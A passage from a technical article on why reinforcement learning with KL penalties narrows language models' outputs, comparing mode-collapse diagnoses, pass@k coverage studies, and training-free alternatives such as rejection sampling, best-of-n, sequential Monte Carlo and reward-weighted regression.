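During training, the policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 to far below the filtered model's, which is about 2.0, and its pass rate rose to nearly 1. The policy ended at a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered model, meaning that 67% of its probability would have to move to match that model. The best policy that a separate search found in the same restricted class was at 0.37. The untrained reference model is at 0.65, which equals its failure rate, so by this measure training at small β brought the policy no closer to the filtered model. Eight other random reference models gave the same pattern.

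The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the policy in the restricted class with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model, which Dymetman also computed, passes only 39% of the time. Few developers would train a model to get from 35% to 39%. Any policy in this class loses either correctness or variety, and minimizing forward KL loses nearly all the improvement in correctness.

The restriction accounts for the loss of only six of the nine passing sequences. Two more are lost because the optimizer fails to find a better policy in this class. A policy in the class can pass every time and still produce three different sequences, by choosing the first token at random and then copying it twice. With suitable probabilities, that policy is closer to the reference model than one that always produces 000, so its penalized reward is higher at every β above zero.

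When Dymetman removed the restriction, so that the class contained the filtered model, gradient ascent at small β still collapsed. Early in training, the reward for passing made the policy nearly deterministic before the weak KL penalty could preserve variety. Starting from a solution at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the optimum.

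### Drift among equally good answers

Many developers now set β to zero when they train reasoning models, which removes the pull towards variety. The dynamics of training then determine how the model divides probability among the tied answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives these dynamics for a policy that chooses among a few outcomes. The advantage of an outcome is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under gradient ascent on the policy's logits (the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities), the log of the ratio between the probabilities of B and C changes at the rate

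p(B) × advantage(B) − p(C) × advantage(C)

B and C have the same reward and so the same advantage, but the more likely one gains probability faster. In the running example, the ratio of B's probability to C's starts at 5 to 1. It rises to about 19 to 1 by the time the failure rate has fallen from 70% to 10%, and to about 60 to 1 at a 1% failure rate. The filtered model would have kept it at 5 to 1. This calculation uses exact gradients and an unrestricted policy, so the change in the ratio is not due to sampling noise or a limited network. A small KL penalty would eventually pull C back up, but the pull is weak because it is proportional to both β and C's probability, which by then is small.

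Sampling noise adds a second kind of drift. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between nodes of a graph, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. They prove that without a KL penalty, once the policy has stopped making mistakes, its expected divergence from an even spread over valid steps never falls. The average update is then zero, but each update reinforces whichever path the model sampled, and these random changes make the distribution more uneven on average. In their experiment, the model kept losing variety after it reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs of nodes, until it produced only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell during this period. A KL penalty preserved variety but lowered training accuracy.

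The proof assumes that a correct path always earns a reward of 1. But GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1, samples a group of answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When every answer in the group passes, the difference is zero and the expected-reward term produces no update. This would stop the second drift, but not the drift that occurs before the model reaches perfect accuracy.

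### Theorem proving in Lean

Formal proof is a good setting for studying these effects in a real model. Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess can't pass. Variety is also useful, since a hard theorem may require an unusual proof.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. They took about 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset and held back 200 for testing. They trained the model with each method for 200 steps of 512 proofs, roughly three passes over the data.

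They measured results by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which they call precision. Pass@256, which they call coverage, shows how many problems the model can solve given 256 attempts at each.

Their own method takes the filtered model for each problem as an explicit target and varies only the measure of distance to it. It uses the α-divergences, a family with a parameter α that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. During training, an answer x sampled from the policy q earns

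(f(x)/q(x))^(1−α) − 1

up to a cap of 10. A failing answer always earns −1, because f(x) is zero. To compute f(x), the program needs the reference model's pass rate on the problem, and it estimates this from the samples it is already drawing.

Suppose that a partly trained policy in the running example is (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), so that it fails now and then and has begun to neglect C:

| Answer | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
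|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 |
| B | −0.01 | about 0 |
| C | 1.47 | 0.001 |

At α = 0.25, the neglected answer receives a large bonus. At α = 0.999, all correct answers receive almost the same reward, so the method is nearly plain reward maximization. The method is still well defined because α-divergences with α below 1 are finite even when the policy can fail.

GRPO had a much higher pass@1 than the reference model, but the reference model's pass@k overtook GRPO's at about k = 16. With the α-divergence method, α = 0.999 was about as precise as the reinforcement learning methods and usually had better coverage. α = 0.25 had the highest pass@256 of any method in the comparison, and higher than the reference model's. Its pass@1 was clearly better than the reference model's but well below GRPO's. Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy for the model, but the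 model could no longer solve many hard ones. For one theorem, GRPO produced sixteen identical proofs.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered model is the right target and that the loss of diversity comes from the reverse KL. Their evidence that the divergence matters is good, because α was the main difference between their own runs. Their argument about GRPO is weaker. By default they trained with β = 0, so their main GRPO baseline maximizes expected reward alone, and the equivalence between penalized reward and reverse KL to the tilted distribution does not cover it. This objective gives the filtered model the same score as a model that repeats one proof, so the run shows where training drifts among policies with equal expected reward.

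The equivalence does apply to one GRPO variant in the experiment, which used β = 0.1. It gained less precision than unpenalized GRPO but kept roughly the reference model's coverage. Like α = 0.25, it made few of the solvable problems unsolvable. A reverse KL with a substantial penalty therefore did not cause the collapse in this experiment, although α = 0.25 still had better coverage.

These results all come from one model family on one task. Small values of α are also unstable without the reward cap, so part of the behaviour at α = 0.25 may come from the cap rather than the divergence.

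### Is the target itself too narrow?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make a different diagnosis. In their view, the optimum of the usual objective often has little variety to begin with, so a perfect optimizer would collapse too. They start from the ratio between any two answers under the tilted distribution:

log(p\*(x)/p\*(y)) = log(p₀(x)/p₀(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β

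Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the better one is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely under the target, so it gets nearly all of the pair's probability despite the small difference in reward.

Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this problem because they give all correct answers the same reward. The ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers is therefore the same under the target as under the reference model, at every β. B stays five times as likely as C whether β is 10 or 0.001, so weakening the penalty does not make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

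GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as a second route to a narrow target. The target is narrow only if the reference model's correct answers already were. The filtered model has exactly the variety that conditioning preserves, so anyone who considers that a defect wants more variety than the reference model had. That is reasonable in drug discovery, for instance, but the objection applies to conditioning as much as to maximizing.

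Their fix changes the rewards. It sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β(log p₀(z) − log p₀(y))

The extra term cancels the differences between the reference model's probabilities for good answers, so all good answers become equally likely under the target. In the running example, the anchor is B, C's reward rises from 1 to 1 + β log 5, and the target at small β is (0, 0.5, 0.5). An even spread over everything that passes is attractive for two short answers but a stranger goal for long proofs, because most texts that pass are padded versions of shorter ones. In practice, the algorithm uses only the answers that the policy samples, which limits the problem.

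In a test of the fix, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and either answer earned a reward of 1. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the reference model favours. With the modified rewards, many runs gave the two answers about equally often.

The collapse in this experiment supports their diagnosis less well than it first appears to. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that gives only 1s has therefore missed its target, unless the reference model almost never produced a valid 2. Any run that settled on 2 missed it whatever the ratio was, because equal rewards never make the less likely answer the more likely one. The runs resemble the drift among tied answers. The modified rewards may have helped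 by moving the target to an even split, where neither answer starts with an advantage.

The method also did well on open-ended chat questions, where a learned reward model gives graded scores and the diagnosis applies more directly. Under a reward model not used in training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.32 when trained with GRPO, 1.45 with the method using a reverse KL penalty, and 1.60 with the method using a forward one. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0, 4.1 and 4.6 respectively, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. The same group also applied the method to two drug-design tasks, where the number of good molecules rose by 4% at the looser of two quality thresholds and by about 12% at the stricter one.

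### Separating the two diagnoses

The dispute over the direction of the KL is partly about terminology. GX-Chen and colleagues compare two penalties for distance from the reference model, KL(q||p₀) and KL(p₀||q). Each penalty produces a different target, and they show that both targets can be narrow. When correct answers earn equal rewards, both targets keep the reference model's ratios among those answers. Kruszewski and colleagues hold the target fixed and change how training measures the distance to it. The two results are compatible. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the distinction explicit, stating that the regularizer determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimizes.

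They do disagree about what causes the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues expect a flexible network to reach nearly the same distribution whichever divergence it minimizes. If large language models were flexible enough and training were long enough, changing α would have made little difference in Lean, but it made a large one. The target alone therefore can't explain the loss of variety, at least for that model and that length of training.

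A more direct test would compare the trained model with the filtered model. On any problem that the reference model solves fairly often, one can sample proofs from it, discard the failures, and measure how varied the rest are. If the trained model's proofs are equally varied, its narrowness comes from the target. If they are much less varied, the training process is at fault, and changing the target would at most hide the problem. For a run with β = 0, the comparison still measures how much variety was lost, but the objective specifies no single target that the run could have missed.

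If the route causes the loss of variety, the network may be unable to represent the target, or training may fail to find it. To distinguish these, Kruszewski and colleagues propose a future experiment in which training starts at a low α and raises it gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α from the start, the path of training matters. If the two end with the same coverage, the loss comes from the best compromise the network can represent. In Dymetman's toy model, the limit on what the model could represent removed six sequences and the training path removed two more, which suggests that both will matter.

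Experiments that change the target and the divergence together can't show which one is responsible. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the reverse KL and add a term to GRPO that pulls the policy towards a spread-out distribution over each group of sampled answers, weighted by exponentiated reward. On hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, their model's solutions scored 43.9% on a measure of quality, against 40.1% for GRPO, and mathematical reasoning improved by 2 points. But by their own analysis, GRPO's implicit target is a single best answer, which forward KL would copy just as faithfully. Their new term uses a higher temperature, which broadens the target, and squared error instead of the forward KL for stability. The gains are evidence for keeping variety during training, but they are compatible with blaming either the target or the reverse KL.

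### What training does to coverage

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to the question of whether reasoning models lose solutions in general. It tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at small k, where k is the number of attempts per problem, but the original, or base, models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

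With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer rested on valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a set of unit tests.

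They also found that the problems the trained models solved were nearly a subset of those the base models could solve, and that the base models assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. This is roughly what conditioning would produce, since it only filters the reference model's outputs and adds no new ones. A model distilled from a stronger one, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model at every k.

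Conditioning on success would not cause this loss of coverage. The filtered model always passes on every problem that the reference model can solve at all, so its pass@256 can't be lower than the reference model's. The same is true of every other maximizer of expected reward, even one that repeats a single correct answer for each problem. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. This model was far from any optimum of its objective. It had improved on problems it could already solve and lost some of its rare successes on others.

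With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), pass@1 was about the same as without a penalty, and pass@128 was much lower. The penalized GRPO run in Lean, which kept its coverage, used a β a hundred times larger. By the odds formula, the target at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of passing by about 22,000, enough to take a problem from one success in 256 attempts to 99%. At β = 0.001 the factor is exp(1000), and the penalty is too small to influence training much. This may explain why the weak penalty failed to preserve coverage, but not why pass@128 was lower than with no penalty.

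Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature so that its output entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. More randomness evidently does not bring back the solutions that training suppressed.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the suppression in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. A single success among them suggests that p is around one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on the problem can't improve coverage, but it still concentrates the model on the answers it happens to sample. Only problems with no success among the eight answers leave room for coverage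 to improve.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a standard mathematics dataset. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, a measure of coverage, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed. With no successes to reinforce, these updates could only make the sampled failures less likely. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. When they instead trained only on problems with some successes, coverage fell, and it fell more at higher success rates. This is strong evidence that the choice of problems matters as well as the divergence, because only the training problems changed.

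Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. But 256 failures do not show that the base model could not solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and then has a 23% chance of solving it in the next 256 attempts without any training. Some of the changes in both directions must therefore be due to chance. The rise in coverage from the selective updates is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add something new.

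The disagreement over whether training gives a model new abilities is partly about what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly: the trained model must solve a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. With unlimited attempts, a language model that gives every text some probability can solve any problem whose solution is short enough for it to write, so this definition makes expansion almost impossible. (The common practice of cutting off the least likely tokens when sampling reduces some probabilities to zero, but which ones depends on the sampling settings.) *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, accepts the limit in principle and adds that its severity depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. In one long training run it describes, the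 range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and levelled off on others.

With a finite sampling budget, reweighting can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already perform, which the model then combines into solutions it did not produce before. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for a practical experiment to count the problem as solvable. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Those solutions already had a positive probability under the base model, so conditioning on success could also have produced them, but drawing 256 samples and keeping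 the ones that passed would almost never have found one.

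## Sampling from the conditioned distribution without training

A developer can sample from the tilted distribution without further training. The tilted distribution is a posterior, and statisticians have long sampled from posteriors by generating candidates from a simpler distribution and selecting among them. With a language model, the candidates come from the reference model.

### Rejection sampling

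Rejection sampling implements the conditioning directly. It draws an answer x from the reference model, accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and repeats until an answer is accepted. This probability is the p(O=1 | x) that defines the optimality variable, so each acceptance is a simulated success.

The method is exact. The chance that a single draw produces x and is accepted is p₀(x) exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). Rescaled to sum to 1 over all answers, these chances are the tilted distribution. In the running example at β = 0.1:

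| Answer | Reference probability | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.402 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.595 |

About 8% of draws are accepted, so each answer takes about 12 draws on average. At β = 1 the acceptance rate is 57%. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the general acceptance rate as the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) over the reference model's answers. It recommends a small β only when the reward model is accurate.

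The developer has to know r_max. If they guess too high, the method is still exact but slower. In the example, using 1.2 instead of 1.0 would mean 88 draws per answer. If they guess too low, the method treats all answers with rewards above the guess as equally good.

With a pass-or-fail reward and β close to zero, the procedure is to draw samples until one passes, which gives a sample from the filtered model. Because the model isn't trained, training can't reduce the variety of its outputs.

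### Best-of-n

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, a different method that draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In the running example, best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240. It returns A or B if no draw is C, which has probability 0.95⁴ = 0.815. The distribution over A, B and C is therefore (0.240, 0.574, 0.186). For rewards without ties, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general probability of x as F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a reference answer scores no higher than x and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores lower.

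Best-of-4 does not produce a tilted distribution. Tilting multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so the logarithm of the multiplier rises linearly with reward, with slope 1/β. Best-of-4 multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.343, 2.30 and 3.71. The step from A to B gives β = 0.32, while the step from B to C gives β = 0.42. No single β fits both because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Raising C's reward from 1 to 100 would not change the best-of-4 distribution, but sampling from the tilted distribution at β = 1 would then give C almost every time.

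Pass-or-fail rewards are an exception because there is only one reward difference to fit, the one between failing and passing. If B and C both pass and ties are broken at random, best-of-4 gives (0.240, 0.633, 0.127), which is exactly the tilted distribution at a β of about 0.50. But the matching β depends on the problem. Where the reference model passes only 1% of the time, the β that matches best-of-4 is about 0.71.

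Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. Researchers had often treated this formula as exact. Its derivation assumes that every answer has negligible probability. Let u be the fraction of reference answers that score below a given answer. For one draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is the formula. For best-of-4 in the running example, the formula gives 0.64, but the true divergence is 0.46. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, while the true value never exceeds 3.00, the divergence of a policy that always gives C. The formula is accurate when n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as is usual with long texts. Otherwise, it overstates how far best-of-n moves from the reference model,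 which makes the method look less efficient than it is.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Even with graded rewards, the difference between best-of-n and the tilted distribution can be tiny. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 has a β of about 0.33 and probabilities (0.245, 0.551, 0.203). Its expected reward is 0.6935, compared with 0.6930 for best-of-4.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a policy stays within the same KL budget as the tilted distribution and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. In the example, this bound is about 0.001. The paper then considers a simplified language model that chooses each token independently, with a reward that adds up over tokens. It proves that if n grows as exp(mδ), where m is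 the length of the text and δ is the KL budget per token, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution goes to zero.

The theorem still allows the total divergence to grow with length, as long as it grows more slowly than m. It also requires an enormous n. A text of 1,000 tokens with a budget of 0.05 per token needs exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, samples. Yang and colleagues' numerical tests are more relevant to practice. For randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000.

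*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the limit theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. It also shows that, for a single output whose possible rewards never tie, the two distributions are identical exactly when the reward is a linear function of log u. This follows from the density n uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is a constant plus (n − 1) log u. Best-of-n therefore always acts like tilting with the logarithm of an answer's rank as the reward.

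If the developer cares about win rate (the chance that an output beats a fresh answer from the reference model), the reward is u itself. Beirami and colleagues report that Gui and colleagues (2024) found best-of-n to be close to the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence when every answer has negligible probability. At n = 4, best-of-n wins 80% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the optimal policy with the same divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) narrows the gap by choosing the number of draws from a Poisson distribution, which brings the density in u close to the exponential one that tilting produces.

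All of these results take the reward as given. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses an imperfect reward model. More draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but also that one of them is scored too highly. With enough draws, the second effect outweighs the first. With a weak reward model and 8,192 draws per question, best-of-n lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics by about 6%, although with two better reward models it raised accuracy by 12% to 13%.

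Huang and colleagues point out that even the exact tilted distribution can fall short of the best achievable guarantee, whatever the β. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ²-divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. The new optimum multiplies p₀(x) by (r(x) − λ)/β, or by zero where that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example at β = 0.1, this optimum is (0, 0.75, 0.25). With the weak reward model, this method left accuracy roughly unchanged. In most of their other comparisons the two methods were close, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

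### Why rare successes are expensive

A method that returns one of its complete draws can't return an answer more often than it draws it, so making an answer k times as likely as under the reference model takes at least k draws on average. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution raises the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.595, a factor of 11.9. Rejection sampling uses exactly 11.9 draws on average, so no other exact method of this kind can use fewer.

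The number of draws needed is at least exp(KL(p\*||p₀)), because the largest ratio between two distributions can't be smaller than the exponential of the average log-ratio. Each additional unit of KL divergence multiplies this minimum by about 2.7. A filtered model with reference pass rate s needs 1/s draws, so a success that occurs once in a million attempts takes a million draws. For the tilted distribution, Huang and colleagues estimate that roughly exp(R_max/β) draws are needed, where rewards run from 0 to R_max. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 22,000. The running example takes only 12 draws because the reference model already produces the best answer 5% of the time.

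Best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance, which limits how far the output distribution can shift. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) estimates, under strong assumptions, that best-of-n approximates a tilted distribution whose β is roughly proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving β would then require raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 draws to 10,000.

Training uses compute once to move the policy away from the reference model, and the trained policy then produces each output in a single attempt. Sampling without training avoids the errors of training but needs extra compute for every output.

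### Sequential Monte Carlo

Selecting among unfinished outputs avoids this minimum. In the earlier example, the model completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts because it gets each step right only half the time. If a checker can recognize a mistake as soon as it occurs, we can run ten attempts side by side and, after each step, replace the failed ones with copies of those still on track. This fails only if all ten go wrong at the same step, so it reaches a correct solution 98% of the time, using 200 steps in total.

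Sequential Monte Carlo generalizes this to graded evidence. Each partial output s carries a weight, which depends on its value

V(s) = log E[exp(future reward/β)]

where the average is over the ways the reference model might continue from s. When the reward comes only at the end, moving from s to s′ multiplies the weight by exp(V(s′) − V(s)). From time to time the algorithm resamples: it draws a new set of partial outputs from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and then makes the weights equal again. With correct values, the result converges to the posterior as the number of parallel outputs grows.

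The savings depend on knowing V, which means predicting success. A second model has to learn V, so the method moves some of the training to that model.

### Agentic Monte Carlo

Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text, so outsiders can't update their weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* applies sequential Monte Carlo to agents built on such models, targeting the posterior that KL-penalized reinforcement learning would aim for. The method first records the agent's attempts at training tasks and fits a small language model to predict the remaining reward from each state. At test time, 15 copies of the agent work in parallel, and the predictor guides resampling at one or two fixed points. The developer then keeps the attempt with the highest reward.

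That last step is best-of-n, so the final output is not a sample from the posterior. It also makes plain best-of-15 the right baseline. The experiments cover shopping for a product that fits a description (WebShop), carrying out school science experiments in a text simulator (SciWorld), and crafting items from Minecraft recipes (TextCraft):

| Task | Agent's model | One attempt | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
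|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
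| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In most rows, most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. Resampling usually improves results further, but it made GPT-5.1 worse at crafting. Resampling can hurt even when predictions are perfect. Suppose one of two attempts is certain to succeed and the other certain to fail. Best-of-2 always succeeds, but resampling at β = 1 discards the good attempt about 7% of the time.

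A comparison with GRPO used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on SciWorld:

| Method | Score | Training cost | Cost of running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one attempt | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| GRPO, best-of-5 | 0.185 | $395 | $12 |
| GRPO, best-of-20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| Agentic Monte Carlo, 5 attempts | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| Agentic Monte Carlo, 20 attempts | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |

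Sampling does better than the trained model with 20 attempts but worse with 5. It costs less to set up, but running it costs about 40 times as much as a single attempt by the trained model, so with heavy use it would soon cost more overall.

The method is also guaranteed to have the same target as reinforcement learning only if the environment responds predictably. It includes the environment's responses in the reference model and considers only moves from one state to the next, whether the agent's action or luck caused them. Resampling therefore copies a lucky attempt as readily as a skilful one, whereas reinforcement learning can change only the agent's actions. The luck is harmless if the developer can use the result of the selected attempt, such as a filled shopping basket, but an agent that had to start again could not count on the same luck.

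### Sharpening a model without a reward

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from a distribution defined without a reward or verifier. It raises the reference model's probability for each whole text to a power α, usually 4, and normalizes. The result is formally a tilted distribution with log p₀(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). When α = 4, drawing four texts independently and conditioning on all four being identical gives the same distribution. Agreement among the model's own samples is useful evidence only if its likely answers tend to be right. In the running example, α = 4 gives A, the worst answer, a probability of 98%.

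Sharpening whole texts differs from the common practice of sampling each token at a low temperature. Suppose one opening token leads to a single continuation, with total probability 0.44, and another leads to two continuations with probability 0.28 each. At α = 2, sharpening whole texts gives the first token a probability of 0.55, because it leads to the most likely text. Sharpening token by token gives it only 0.38, because the second token has a higher total probability, 0.56.

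Nobody can normalize over all texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It repeatedly picks a random position in the current text, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the relative probabilities. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report these percentages of problems solved:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
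|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The sharpened model came close to GRPO without any training, and on mathematics it kept the base model's coverage at large k. But low temperature alone provides most of the gain over ordinary sampling. The largest advantage over GRPO that Karan and Du report, about 60 points on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, is against a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training.

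The sampler generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the waste to choosing positions uniformly, when only a few uncertain tokens determine how a solution develops. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the algorithm with sequential Monte Carlo and reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

A faster sampler does not help if the target distribution is wrong for the task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The sampler solved 13.8% of the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for always taking the most likely next token. On the problems from 2022 to 2024, it solved 10.0%, compared with 11.1%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often highly probable under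 a language model, so a target based on probability alone may well favour it.

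## Reward-weighted regression: conditioning repeated until it maximizes

Reward-weighted regression trains the policy on its own successful samples and draws the next batch from the trained policy, whereas rejection sampling draws every candidate from the same reference model. One round is Bayesian conditioning, but repeating it leads, under suitable assumptions, to the policy that maximizes expected reward.

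### One round

In *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, Peters and Schaal extended Dayan and Hinton's learning rule into an iterative procedure. The program runs the policy and records each action and its reward. It then fits a new policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by its reward, and repeats the process with the new policy.

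If the policy can represent any distribution, the best fit is the weighted distribution. In the running example, the weighted probabilities are 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for B and 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.39, gives the new policy (0.359, 0.513, 0.128).

This is exact conditioning whenever the rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the reward is the probability of success, so that p(O=1 | x) = r(x), Bayes' rule gives

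p(x | O=1) = p₀(x) r(x) / E[r]

where E[r], here 0.39, is the reference model's overall chance of success. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) describes an equivalent procedure: label each outcome a success with probability equal to its reward, then imitate only the actions that led to successes. Larger non-negative rewards can be scaled down first, because multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the fit.

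Peters and Schaal wanted to make a robot's hand follow a desired path without using a model of the arm's mechanics. Their policy computed a motor command as a linear function of features of the arm's state, then added Gaussian noise for exploration. For this policy, the maximum-likelihood fit is a weighted linear regression. They considered only immediate rewards. Because their costs had no upper bound, they weighted each command by τ exp(−τc), where c is its cost. The algorithm also adjusted τ to make the weights more selective as the commands improved. Adjusting τ made learning about four times faster in a one-dimensional example. A simulated three-joint arm learned nearly optimal commands in about two hours of robot time.

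### The expectation–maximization reading

Dayan and Hinton's guarantee that a round never lowers the expected reward follows from Jensen's inequality. For any policy π and any distribution q over actions,

log E_π[r(x)] ≥ E_q[log(π(x) r(x) / q(x))]

The expectation step sets q to the old policy reweighted by reward, which makes the two sides equal for the old policy. The maximization step holds q fixed and chooses the π that maximizes the right side. Only log π(x) depends on π, so this step is the weighted fit. The right side can't fall, and the left side is always at least as large, so the expected reward can't fall either.

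The left side is the logarithm of the probability of success. The algorithm as a whole therefore searches for the policy that makes success most likely, and Bayesian conditioning is only its expectation step. The variational account of RLHF uses a similar bound but adjusts only q and keeps the reference model fixed, whereas here q becomes the next reference model.

### What repetition does

Each round multiplies the probabilities by the rewards again, so after n rounds they are proportional to p₀(x) r(x)ⁿ:

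| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.39 |
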